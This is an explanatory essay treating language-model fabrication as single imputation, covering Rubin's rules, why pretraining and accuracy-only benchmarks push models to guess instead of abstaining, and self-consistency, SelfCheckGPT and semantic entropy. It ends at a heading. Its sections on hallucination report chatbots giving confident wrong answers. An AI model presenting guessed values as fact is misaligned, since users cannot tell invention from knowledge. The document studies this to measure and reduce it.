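# Fabrication by language models as single imputation, and how to represent what was filled in

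## What is imputation, and why does filling each gap once understate variance?

Imputation replaces a missing value in a dataset with an estimate, so that an analyst can work with the data as if they were complete. Nearly all surveys, clinical trials and administrative registers contain gaps, and many statistical packages drop every person with a missing value by default. This can discard a lot of usable data. Van Buuren's *Ad-hoc solutions* cites an estimate that in political science more than half of all records are incomplete on average.

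Single imputation fills each missing value once and treats the filled value as observed. Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, fills the gaps several times with random draws, analyses each completed dataset and pools the results. Statisticians use it because single imputation makes results look more certain than they are. They had measured this effect long before there were language models, whose invented answers resemble a single filled value.

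Suppose a researcher wants to know the mean weight of a population and weighs 100 people picked at random, but a faulty battery erases 40 of the readings. The 60 surviving weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg. The sample mean will differ from the population mean by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so here it is 10/√60 = 1.29 kg. Its square, the variance of the mean, is 100/60 = 1.667. Most of the arithmetic below uses variances because, unlike standard errors, they can be added together when their sources are independent.

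A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Coverage is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. If the standard error is right, coverage is 95%.

The researcher knows nothing about the other 40 people, so those people cannot make the estimate more precise. Dropping them therefore gives the correct standard error, 1.29. This makes the example a good test, since any procedure that fills the 40 gaps and gives a smaller standard error overstates the precision of the estimate.

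### Why values go missing

Whether filling gaps can work depends on why the values are missing. In 1976, Rubin sorted the reasons into three mechanisms, and van Buuren illustrates each with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being missing. A flat battery is the standard example, and is the assumed cause of the missing data for the 100 people.

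Data are missing at random (a confusing name) when the chance that a value is missing is equal only within groups defined by the observed data. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft floor than on a hard one. If the researcher noted the type of floor, the weights recorded on soft floors are a fair guide to the weights lost there, and the analyst can use them to fill the gaps.

Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. For example, a scale might fail more often when weighing heavier people. University of Michigan guidelines give income reported in surveys as another possible case.

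With the data alone, no filling method can detect the error this last mechanism causes. Suppose the 40 lost weights belong to people who are on average 5 kg heavier than the other 60. Any method that fills the gaps from the 60 will put the mean 0.4 × 5 = 2 kg too low, while the standard error stays at about 1.29. The 95% interval then contains the true mean only about 66% of the time. More draws do not help, because every draw comes from the same wrong distribution. Van Buuren suggests collecting more data on the causes of the missingness, or running what-if analyses to see how far the results move. The rest of the example uses the flat-battery case.

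### Filling each gap once

The quickest fix is mean imputation, which puts the average of the observed values into every gap. The researcher's 40 filled weights then equal the mean and add nothing to the sum of squared deviations, which remains 59 × 100 = 5,900. Software that treats all 100 weights as observed divides this sum by 99 and gets a variance of 59.6, or a standard deviation of 7.72 kg. Dividing that by √100 gives a standard error of 0.77 kg. This is too small because the filled values reduce the spread and are also counted as extra observations. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.51 kg either side of the mean instead of the correct 2.53 kg, and its coverage is about 76%.

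Mean imputation also distorts relations between variables. In a set of daily air-quality readings from 1973, van Buuren filled the missing ozone values with the mean. The standard deviation of ozone fell from 33 to 28.7, and its correlation with solar radiation fell from 0.35 to 0.30.

Regression imputation makes a better guess by using other variables. If the researcher had everyone's height, a line fitted to the 60 complete cases would give a predicted weight for each of the other 40. Each prediction is the most likely value under the fitted line, but the predictions all lie exactly on the line, while real weights would scatter around it. In the ozone data, this raised the correlation to 0.39. Van Buuren calls regression imputation and its machine-learning versions "probably the most dangerous" of the simple methods because the filled values look so good. The method does little harm when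 its predictions are close to perfect, but in that case hardly any information was missing.

Stochastic regression imputation adds random noise to each prediction, with the same spread as the observed data around the regression line. Without height or another predictor, this means drawing each missing weight from a normal distribution centred on the observed mean, with a standard deviation of 10 kg (treated as known from here on). The spread of the 100 weights is now about right, and software reports a standard error for the mean of 10/√100 = 1.00 kg.

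The true standard error is 1.44, larger than both 1.00 and 1.29. The mean of the completed data equals the mean of the 60 plus 0.4 times the average of 40 noise terms. That average has variance 100/40 = 2.5, and multiplying by 0.4² gives 0.4. Adding the variance of the mean of the 60 gives 1.667 + 0.4 = 2.067, whose square root is 1.44. Coverage is about 83%. *On Kalman Filtering, Parameter Uncertainty and Variances after Single and Multiple Imputation* (Knottnerus, 2022), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, gives the general formula. With p values observed, q missing, n in all and population variance σ², the variance of the mean after one random draw per gap is σ²(1/p + q/n²). Knottnerus puts the coverage at 82.7% when 60% of people respond and the analyst ignores the imputation.

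The analyst fills in the 40 missing weights to estimate something about the population, and the method that best recovers the true weights is not the best one for that purpose, as van Buuren argues in *Imputation is not prediction*. If the lost weights turned up later, the mean-filled values would miss them by about 10 kg and the values with added noise by about 14 kg (root mean squared error), even though adding noise is the better imputation method. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) finds that published benchmarks commonly rank methods by prediction error, which favours the wrong ones. In one of its examples, with 5,000 observations and about half the values of one variable missing, a regression slope whose true value was 1 was estimated at about 1.5 after filling with predictions and about 1.03 after filling with random draws.

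### Filling each gap several times

One random draw restores the spread of the data, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on that particular draw. Multiple imputation estimates this by repeating the draw. Van Buuren's *Multiple imputation in a nutshell* describes three steps: create several completed datasets, run the ordinary analysis on each, and pool the results. The datasets differ only in the filled cells, and how much they differ depends on how much the rest of the record reveals about the missing value. If a survey respondent can walk but skipped the question about getting up from a chair, nearly every draw will be "yes". If a woman's height is missing and the record contains only her sex, the draws will vary widely.

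The pooling formulas are known as Rubin's rules. Call the quantity that the analysis is meant to estimate, such as a mean or a regression coefficient, the estimand. Each of m completed datasets yields an estimate of it and a variance for that estimate. Then:

- The pooled estimate is the average of the m estimates.
- The within variance U is the average of the m reported variances. It measures ordinary sampling error, as if the data were complete.
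- The between variance B is the variance of the m estimates around their average, with m − 1 in the denominator.
- The total variance is T = U + (1 + 1/m)B.

Van Buuren, in *Why and when multiple imputation works*, derives the total variance from a standard identity that splits uncertainty about the estimand, given only the observed data, into two parts. The first, estimated by U, is the uncertainty that would remain if a particular filling were correct, averaged over all plausible fillings. The second, estimated by B, is the variance of the answer from one filling to another. The total also includes B/m because an average over a limited number of fillings is itself a little noisy. Leaving it out makes intervals too short when m is small.

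In the example, suppose the researcher repeats the random filling many times, always drawing around the observed mean. The estimated variance from each completed dataset is 100/100, so U = 1.0. The estimates differ only through the averaged noise, which contributed 0.4, so B = 0.4. With m large enough to ignore B/m, T = 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the standard error is 1.18. T is still too small, because the noise averages out across the repetitions and leaves the pooled estimate at the mean of the 60 observed values, which has a variance of 1.667. Coverage is about 93%, much better than 83% but still below 95%.

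### Proper and improper imputation

The shortfall arises because every draw was centred on the same number. Suppose the 60 people averaged 70 kg. The researcher drew all the missing weights around 70 as though it were the population mean, but it is only an estimate, with a standard error of 1.29. If the true mean is 72, the mean of every completed dataset is too low by about the same amount, so comparing the datasets cannot reveal the error.

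The remedy is to draw the mean as well. For each completed dataset, the researcher first draws a mean from a normal distribution centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 1.29, then draws 40 weights around that mean. (If the standard deviation is also unknown, it must be drawn first; *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* (Gaffert, Meinfelder and Bosch, 2016) gives the steps.) The estimate now varies between datasets because of both the drawn mean, with variance 1.667, and the averaged noise, with variance 2.5. So B = 0.4² × (1.667 + 2.5) = 0.667, and T = 1.0 + 0.667 = 1.667, which gives the correct standard error of 1.29.

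Missingness accounts for B/T = 0.667/1.667 = 0.4 of the total variance, the same as the share of people whose weights were lost. The two shares are equal for a single variable with nothing to predict it. Good predictors make the share of information missing smaller than the share of values missing.

| What the researcher does | Reported standard error (kg) | Actual standard error (kg) | Coverage of 95% interval |
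|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the 60 observed weights | 1.29 | 1.29 | 95% |
| Fills every gap with the mean | 0.77 | 1.29 | about 76% |
| Draws once per gap, mean held fixed | 1.00 | 1.44 | about 83% |
| Draws many times, mean held fixed | 1.18 | 1.29 | about 93% |
| Draws many times, mean drawn too | 1.29 | 1.29 | 95% |

Imputation is proper when the draws also reflect uncertainty about the imputation model's own parameters, here the mean, so drawing many times around a fixed mean is improper. Van Buuren defines proper imputation more formally with three conditions, which apply when the complete sample of 100 stays fixed and the battery fails on a different 40 people each time. The pooled estimate must on average equal the estimate from the complete sample. U must on average equal the variance that the complete sample would have given. B, with its 1/m correction, must be at least as large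 as the variance of the pooled estimate from one battery failure to the next, which in the example is 100 × (1/60 − 1/100) = 0.667. Draws around a fixed mean satisfy the conditions on the estimate and on U (very nearly), but their B of 0.4 is too small. A procedure can be proper for one estimand and improper for another.

When the imputation model includes predictors, the whole fitted line is uncertain. Van Buuren's *How to generate multiple imputations* uses weekly records of one English house's gas use and the outside temperature. For a week at 5°C, the fitted line gives 4.04 units of gas, and the simplest draws scatter around that point. Proper draws scatter around several lines, each plausible given the data. Adding whether the house was insulated that week as a predictor shifts the draws and narrows their spread, because the model can then predict gas use more closely.

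A simulation based on the same house, in Van Buuren's *Imputation under the normal linear normal*, gives the same ranking. Van Buuren generated 10,000 datasets, deleted half the outcomes at random, filled each gap five times and checked the coverage of the intervals for a regression slope. Filling with predictions gave 65.2% coverage. Adding noise raised it to 90.8%, and drawing the parameters as well raised it to 95.1%. Dropping the incomplete cases did just as well, with 94.6% coverage and shorter intervals, because only the outcome was missing and so, as in the weighing example, the incomplete cases added no information about the slope. Van Buuren recommends always including parameter uncertainty, but notes that it matters less as the sample grows.

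Improper imputation is easy to do by accident. Predictive mean matching fills a gap with the recorded value of someone whose predicted value is similar, and many packages use it by default for continuous variables. Gaffert and colleagues reviewed the existing software and found that all of it was improper to some degree and underestimated total variance, badly in small samples.

### Whether the parameter draws are needed

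Some statisticians reject the claim that the mean has to be drawn afresh. Knottnerus goes further and calls it "incorrect and misleading" to say that single imputation systematically underestimates the variance. On this view, the underestimate arises because analysts apply the complete-data formula to incomplete data. Someone who fills each gap once at random and then uses σ²(1/p + q/n²) will correctly report 1.44 and get intervals with 95% coverage. The researcher can also work out B from one completed dataset, since in the example it equals U × q/p = 1.0 × 40/60 = 0.667. This contradicts the claim by Pan, Wei and He, in *Differentiated Effects of Data Analyses on Between- and Within-Imputation Variances*, that only multiple imputation can capture B.

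Holding the mean fixed even makes the pooled estimate more precise. With m draws per gap, its variance is 1.667 + 0.4/m, compared with 1.667 + 0.667/m when the mean is drawn too. For five draws, that is 1.75 compared with 1.80.

Von Hippel and Bartlett (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Multiple Imputation*, reach a similar position by changing the pooling formula. They keep the parameters fixed at their best estimates, mainly because drawing them can take hours or days on large datasets. B/U then estimates the share of information missing, here 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. Dividing U by the share not missing gives the correct total, 1.0/0.6 = 1.667, and they add B/m as before.

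Drawing the parameters is not the only way to get the variance right, but the alternatives have drawbacks. Von Hippel and Bartlett's formula becomes unstable when much of the information is missing, and with few draws the estimated share of missing information can exceed 1, which implies a negative variance. They calculate that with 40% of the information missing, a moderately stable standard error (25 degrees of freedom) takes 14 draws with their formula and 4 with Rubin's. At 90%, it takes 2,350 and 22, and they advise switching to a bootstrap, which resamples the data and imputes each resample. Näf also prefers a bootstrap for flexible machine-learning imputers, because Rubin's rules tend to give too small a variance for them, but concedes that little theory supports it. Carpenter (2005) favors multiple imputation on practical grounds, because single random imputation requires deriving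 its own variance formulas, while Rubin's rules need only the estimate and variance that ordinary software already prints.

On either side's account, an analyst who fills each gap once and then treats the filled values as observed, which is what single imputation means here, will understate the variance. Van Buuren explains that the standard errors are too small because the usual calculations do not distinguish observed from imputed data. An analyst who keeps track of what was filled can correct for this. Knottnerus's formula takes the numbers of observed and missing values as inputs, so someone who receives 100 weights with no indication that 40 of them are invented cannot use it. Several completed datasets also show which cells were filled, since only those cells differ between them.

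### How many draws are enough

More draws shrink only the B/m term. They do not lower B or make improper draws proper. With the mean held fixed, Rubin's total stays at 1.4 no matter how many draws the researcher makes.

A handful of proper draws is enough for a good estimate. The efficiency of m draws relative to infinitely many is approximately 1/(1 + λ/m), where λ is the share of information missing. *The MI Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, tabulates these values. With λ = 0.4, as in the example, three draws are 88% efficient, five are 93% and twenty are 98%. Five draws give T = 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.667 = 1.8, compared with 1.667 for infinitely many. The traditional advice to use three to five draws is based on calculations like these.

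A reliable standard error takes more draws. B is a variance computed from m numbers, and with m = 5 its standard deviation is about 70% of its value. Rubin's method allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.08 for five draws in the example, and the resulting interval is about 10% longer than the ideal one. Van Buuren, in *How many imputations?*, puts current advice at between 20 and 100 draws. A popular rule of thumb sets the number equal to the percentage of incomplete cases, which would be 40 for the weighing study. Under von Hippel and Bartlett's rule, m should be 1 + 200λ², or 33 draws here, if the standard error is to change by only about 5% when someone repeats the whole imputation. Van Buuren considers five draws enough while the analyst is still building the imputation model, and thinks going beyond five is unlikely to change the substantive conclusions.

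## In what sense is a fabricated answer a single imputation?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a person whose date of birth appears in neither the training text nor the prompt. The date is a missing value, like one of the 40 lost weights. A language model generates text by choosing each word from a probability distribution, so it assigns some probability to every possible reply, including each of 365 dates. It can therefore produce a date even if it has no information about the person.

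The reply a user sees depends on how the software picks it. Picking the most likely answer corresponds to imputing the mode, the most frequent value. Mode imputation is the counterpart of mean imputation for categorical data. Most software only approximates this by taking the most likely word at each step. Sampling one answer corresponds to imputing a single random draw. If the reply is "I don't know", the model has abstained and the cell stays empty.

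In single imputation, the analyst fills a gap and then treats the filled value as observed. The second step is the fault, since multiple imputation fills gaps too. A fabricated answer has the same fault when its wording doesn't distinguish it from an answer based on information, even if it happens to be correct. A day of the year guessed at random will be right about once in 365 times, but the user has no more reason to rely on it that time than on the others.

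Invented answers are usually called "hallucinations", a term that *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses for confident, plausible falsehoods. That definition leaves out guesses that happen to be right and includes some errors that are not imputations. For example, a model that repeats a false date from its training text is reproducing a wrong entry rather than filling an empty cell. Miscounting the letters in a word is not imputation either, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

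### Matching the parts

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the comparison, listing the parts of multiple imputation alongside those of repeated sampling from a language model. In the table, "context" means the text supplied with a question, some of which may be missing.

| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling from a language model |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The correct answer to the question |
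| Complete predictors, observed and missing | Full context, supplied and missing |
| Imputation model | The model's implicit distribution over the missing context |
| Analysis model | The model's distribution over answers, given the full context |
| Estimate from one completed dataset | One sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate | The share of draws that give each answer |
| Within variance, U | Log-probability of the words in a draw (not used) |
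| Between variance, B | Entropy of the sampled answers |
| Total variance, T | Not estimated |
| Share of variance due to missingness, B/T | Not estimated |

A statistician imputes the missing values first and analyses the completed datasets afterwards, and can inspect them in between. A language model does both in one pass, so nobody sees a completed context, and the model may not contain anything that corresponds to one.

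Van Buuren notes that Rubin's rules apply directly to numerical answers. Text answers have no variance, so we measure the spread between draws by entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of draws that give answer k. The entropy is zero when all the draws agree, and for ten draws it reaches its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten differ.

Van Buuren does not estimate the within variance (U), the total variance or the share due to missingness, but suggests that the share could be calculated once someone measures U on the same scale as the between-draw variance (B). The proposed stand-in for U, the log-probability of a draw, is doubtful. Averaged over many draws, the negative log-probability of an answer equals the entropy of the distribution that the answers come from, so it would measure the between-draw spread a second time. In the weighing study, U is the sampling error that would remain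 if the battery had never failed. A birthday has no such error, because anyone with the missing record would know the date. U would then be zero, and missingness would account for all the uncertainty. The between-draw spread carries over most clearly, and it is the part van Buuren tests, by removing context from reading-comprehension questions.

### Why models fill gaps at all

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials), and none abstained or asked for context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that one model gave three different wrong dates when asked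 three times for Kalai's birthday. Those dates are three draws for one empty cell, and someone who asked only once would have seen just one of them.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. The proof relates generating answers to testing whether an answer is valid. The test is applied to a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors, and it labels an answer valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the test's error rate. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the test can do no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time on such questions. Doubling that rate means that the model's error rate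 is at least about the share of questions whose answers were not in the text.

Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts seen exactly once. If an ecologist has caught many species only once, the next catch is quite likely to be a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. With at least 99% probability, the bound is

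error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the correction terms take off about two percentage points, which leaves 18%. Country capitals appear many times, so s is near zero and the bound implies no errors.

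The facts seen once are only a gauge, and a model may know all of them. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows this with a procedure whose error rate almost matches the bound. The procedure memorises every answer in the training data, including those seen once. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks uniformly from all possible answers. This is single random imputation. In the birthday example, it errs about 20% of the time, and one in 365 of its filled-in answers is right by chance.

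The bound depends on strong assumptions. Each question must have one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. There must also be only one way to write each answer, and the training text must be free of errors and contain questions from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last condition is unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails. In its account of earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which are like missing cells that nothing else predicts. A systematic fact is more like a missing weight in a record that includes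 height, because other information helps to predict it.

The model must also be roughly calibrated, meaning that the total probability it gives to its high-probability answers matches how often such answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes towards this, but a model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid every error by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied a simpler setting without prompts and found that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, hallucinate if it gives probability to statements outside its training data, and that more data alone cannot prevent this.

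Experiments support the general relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once, so a hallucination rate below that share is consistent with it. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated a small fine-tuned language model by repeating 5% of its training examples, and hallucination fell by about 40%. They used structured facts about films and invented people, so the size of the effect in large models remains uncertain. The bound also does not explain every fabrication. Models have often invented book and article references, even though publications tend to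 appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor storage of facts the model did see.

### Why scoring rewards a guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to leave the cell empty by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence largely to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, one gave minimal credit for expressing uncertainty and the rest gave none.

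Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8 per 100 questions. With a penalty of L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a one-point penalty. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

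Van Buuren warns against ranking imputation methods by how closely they recover the true values. Accuracy scoring has the same flaw. It favours the most likely answer and gives no credit for showing that others were nearly as likely.

The incentive argument explains why developers might select models that guess, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on classifying invented species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. Overall, 66% of replies left the cell empty and 33.6% filled it. The fill rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst, so permission to abstain was enough for some models but had little effect on others.

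### What a single answer understates

A survey analyst who fills in 40 weights to estimate a population mean doesn't care what any one of those people weighs. Multiple imputation grew out of this kind of work. Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, describes its purpose as valid inference from public databases, whose users did not build them. When someone asks a language model a question, however, the filled-in value is the answer they receive. Van Buuren acknowledges this difference, which is the first weakness in the comparison.

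A fabricated reply to one question leaves out the spread of plausible values for a single cell, which van Buuren reads from how much the imputed value varies across the completed datasets. With only one question, there is no sample mean whose standard error could be too small. The spread for one cell can be much larger than the standard error of a mean. In the weighing study, proper draws for one missing person have a standard deviation of √(100 + 1.667) = 10.1 kg, while the standard error of the mean is 1.29 kg. With 6,000 observed weights instead of 60, the standard error would fall to 0.13 kg, but the spread for one person would still be 10 kg. A user who is told only that this person weighs 70 kg does not learn that the 95% range extends about 20 kg either side.

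The difference also changes which method is best. Statisticians add noise to avoid distorting correlations, but correlations don't matter to a person who wants one answer to one question. The most likely answer has the best chance of being right, so a random draw would usually be a worse reply. The statistical argument therefore supports drawing several answers to find out how much they vary, but not showing the user a random one.

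The two problems are the same when someone calculates with the filled values. Suppose the researcher asks a language model to fill the 40 empty cells and then averages all 100 weights. If the model enters the observed mean in every cell, or draws each weight once around that mean, the software understates the standard error by as much as it did when the researcher filled the gaps in the same way. The model might also rely on what its training text contains about body weight in general. If that made its entries too high on average, the estimated mean would be too high.

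Even one filled-in cell matters if a calculation depends on it. When a model invents one price in a budget, the total includes the full error in that price. For numbers like these, we can draw the value several times and repeat the calculation with each draw, much as Rubin intended. Van Buuren suggests asking a model several times to score a child's development from a caregiver's incomplete report, then pooling the scores into a prediction interval.

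## How do self-consistency and semantic entropy measure uncertainty from repeated answers?

Sampled text answers cannot be averaged like numbers, so we need another way to combine them and measure how much they disagree. Three methods for doing this come from research on language models rather than on missing data. Self-consistency picks the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT keeps one answer and checks it against the others. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups.

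### Self-consistency

Self-consistency began as a way to get more answers right. Researchers already knew that models do better on reasoning problems if they write out their reasoning first. They usually had the model take the most likely word at each step, which gives one line of reasoning and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced this with three steps:

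1. Sample several lines of reasoning for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Read the final answer from each one and ignore the rest.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In one of Wang and colleagues' test questions, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B chose the most likely word at each step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled lines of reasoning did the calculation in different ways and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect ones are less likely to agree.

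With 40 draws per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. On a set of common-sense questions where PaLM already scored 79.0%, the gain was only 1.7 points. Five or ten draws usually gave most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues also found that the vote share, meaning the share of draws that agree with the winner, rose with accuracy. This was a side finding of the original paper, which suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists agreement among sampled answers as one of the standard signals for calibrating a model's confidence.

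Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to that line of reasoning, adjusted for its length, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the adjusted probabilities were all close together. The number of draws that agreed was a much better guide to whether an answer was right than the model's probability for any one draw.

Formally, self-consistency treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable and sums over it, much as multiple imputation averages over missing values. The resemblance is loose for arithmetic, because the question contains everything needed to answer it, and the vote corrects reasoning errors rather than filling gaps in knowledge. Voting requires answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

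### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) presents a method for finding false sentences in a passage without using an outside source or the model's probabilities. The user keeps one answer and samples others only to test it. The sampled answers should repeat the same facts if the model has information about the topic, and contradict each other if it is making the facts up.

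They generated the main answer at temperature 0 and another 20 at temperature 1. (Temperature sets how random the choice of words is. Near 0 the model almost always takes the most likely word, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.) They compared five ways of checking a sentence against the 20 samples, based on text similarity, answers to automatically written quiz questions, word frequencies, contradiction as judged by a small specialised model, and support as judged by a large language model. The last worked best. They asked the large model whether each sample supported the sentence, scored "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averaged the 20 scores.

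GPT-3 wrote the 238 test passages in the style of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong. Each method was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines how many of the false sentences it finds with how many of the sentences it flags are false. Random guessing scores 73.0 on this measure. The best check scored 93.4 and the contradiction check 92.5. GPT-3's own word probabilities scored at most 87.5, and those of a different model, LLaMA-30B, at most 80.9.

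Manakul and colleagues then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Overall this made almost no difference (93.6). It mattered more on the harder task of finding entirely false sentences in passages that were not false throughout. Checking against the Wikipedia paragraph scored 65.3 on that task, compared with 53.2 for checking against the samples and 29.7 for guessing. Checking a model against its own samples therefore missed some errors that checking against a reliable source would have caught.

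In imputation terms, the user sees one completed dataset, and the other samples show which of its cells change from draw to draw. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes SelfCheckGPT as superseded by later measures, including semantic entropy, but newer tools still use its idea. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks single facts rather than whole sentences, and *SelfCheck-Eval* extends the word-frequency check so that words with similar meanings count together.

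### Semantic entropy

The entropy of a set of answers depends on which of them count as different. If a model sometimes writes "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital", its answers differ only in wording. Entropy computed over exact strings counts them as different answers, so it overstates the model's uncertainty about the capital. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to remove the effect of wording. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

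The software groups answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other when read together with the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" match. The software compares each answer with one member of every existing group, then adds it to a group it matches or starts a new group if it matches none. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment, and its groupings agreed with their hand labels for 92.7% of answers on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

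The entropy is then

H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of meaning C. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, give two ways of estimating P(C).

The probability-weighted version uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its word probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean per word, a correction they concede has little theoretical justification. They add these means within each group and divide by the total across all groups, so that the P(C) values sum to 1.

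The count-based version, called discrete semantic entropy, takes P(C) to be the share of draws in group C. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models whose providers hide the probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping with three possible replies to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

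The formula for the estimate has changed since 2023. The earlier version averaged −ln P(C) over the groups found, so every group had the same weight. In the Paris example it would give 1.20, because London would count as much as Paris. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account by the Oxford group that developed the method, says that weighting each group by its probability gave much better results.

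### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the birthday of a minor public figure, and all ten replies have different wordings. The entropy over strings is at its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. Six of the replies mean 3 May, three mean 5 March and one means 12 June. Grouped by meaning, the count-based entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

and the vote share is 0.6.

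For the probability-weighted version, suppose the adjusted probabilities are 0.5 for each reply meaning 3 May, 0.4 for each meaning 5 March and 0.3 for the last reply. The groups add up to 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3, so their shares are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.80. This is lower than in the unweighted version because a likely answer counts twice, once by appearing more often and again through its higher weight. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions usually give similar entropies, probably because the adjusted probabilities of different draws tend to be similar, as they were in the voting experiment.

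In van Buuren's comparison, the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to the pooled estimate, and the entropy corresponds to the between-draw spread. If we code each draw as 1 when it means 3 May and 0 when it doesn't, the average over the ten draws is 0.6. Rubin's pooled estimate is likewise an average over completed datasets. Self-consistency reports only the answer with the largest share.

We can also compute Rubin's between variance directly for a single candidate answer. The ten codes for 3 May have a variance of B = 0.267. Dividing by the number of draws gives B/m = 0.0267, and the square root of that, 0.16, is the standard error of the vote share. Ten draws therefore give only a rough estimate of the model's probability of answering 3 May.

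The vote share is a cruder measure of spread than the entropy because it ignores how the losing votes divide. If the other four replies had all given 5 March, the vote share would still be 0.6 and the entropy would be 0.67. If they had given four different dates, the vote share would be the same but the entropy would be 1.23.

### Results on short answers

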